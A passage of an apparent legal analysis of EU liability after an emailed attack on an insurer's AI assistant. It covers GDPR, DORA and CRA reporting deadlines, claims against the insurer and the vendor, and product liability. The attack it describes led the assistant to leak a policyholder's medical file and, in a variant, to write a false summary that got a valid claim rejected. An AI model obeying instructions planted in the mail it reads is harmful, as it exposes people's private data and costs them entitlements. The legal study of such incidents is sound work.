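| Insurer, under the GDPR | The policyholder, because a leaked medical file probably creates a high risk | Without undue delay |
| Insurer, under DORA | Financial supervisor, if the incident is "major" | Within four hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
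| Vendor, under the CRA | National cybersecurity response team and ENISA, through a shared platform | Early warning by 15:00 on Wednesday 16 December, fuller report by 15:00 on Friday 18 December |

A leak of one file may not count as a major incident under DORA. Malicious access to a system that supports a critical service can count as one even if there are few victims, but it is debatable whether someone who only wrote an email has had such access. The GDPR currently sets a 72-hour limit for reporting a breach, but the EU is still negotiating changes to its data and cybersecurity laws, and Freshfields expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

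The policyholder's best claim is against the insurer under the GDPR. To avoid liability, the insurer would have to prove it wasn't in any way responsible, which would be difficult after it ignored two recommended settings. The policyholder could also sue the vendor if it failed in its own duties as a processor, for example by supplying a search limit that didn't work. If both are responsible for the same damage, either may have to pay the policyholder in full and could then recover the other's share.

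The new Product Liability Directive doesn't apply, because this assistant was on the market before the Directive's rules began to apply. If the vendor had first sold it in January 2027, the policyholder could claim compensation under the Directive for a medically recognised psychological injury, but not for the loss of privacy alone. The vendor couldn't avoid such a claim by blaming the attacker or relying on its contract with the insurer. The insurer's own costs would still depend mainly on that contract.

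The effect of the vendor's warning therefore depends on the claim. The warning gives the vendor a good defence against the insurer's contract claim, because the insurer knew the danger and had working controls. For the same reason, it strengthens the policyholder's case against the insurer. It would help the vendor much less against a product liability claim, since a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. If the vendor had confirmed the flaw but sent no notice, the insurer could more credibly say that it had chosen reasonable settings for the risks it knew about, and it would have a better argument for recovering from the vendor what it paid the policyholder.

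Suppose instead that the insurer had applied both settings, and the attacker had only managed to make the assistant write a false summary, which a handler relied on to reject a valid claim. The vendor's search limit would have worked as promised, since no file leaked. The insurer would still owe the policyholder whatever the policy covered, because its duty to pay valid claims doesn't depend on why its staff misread the email.
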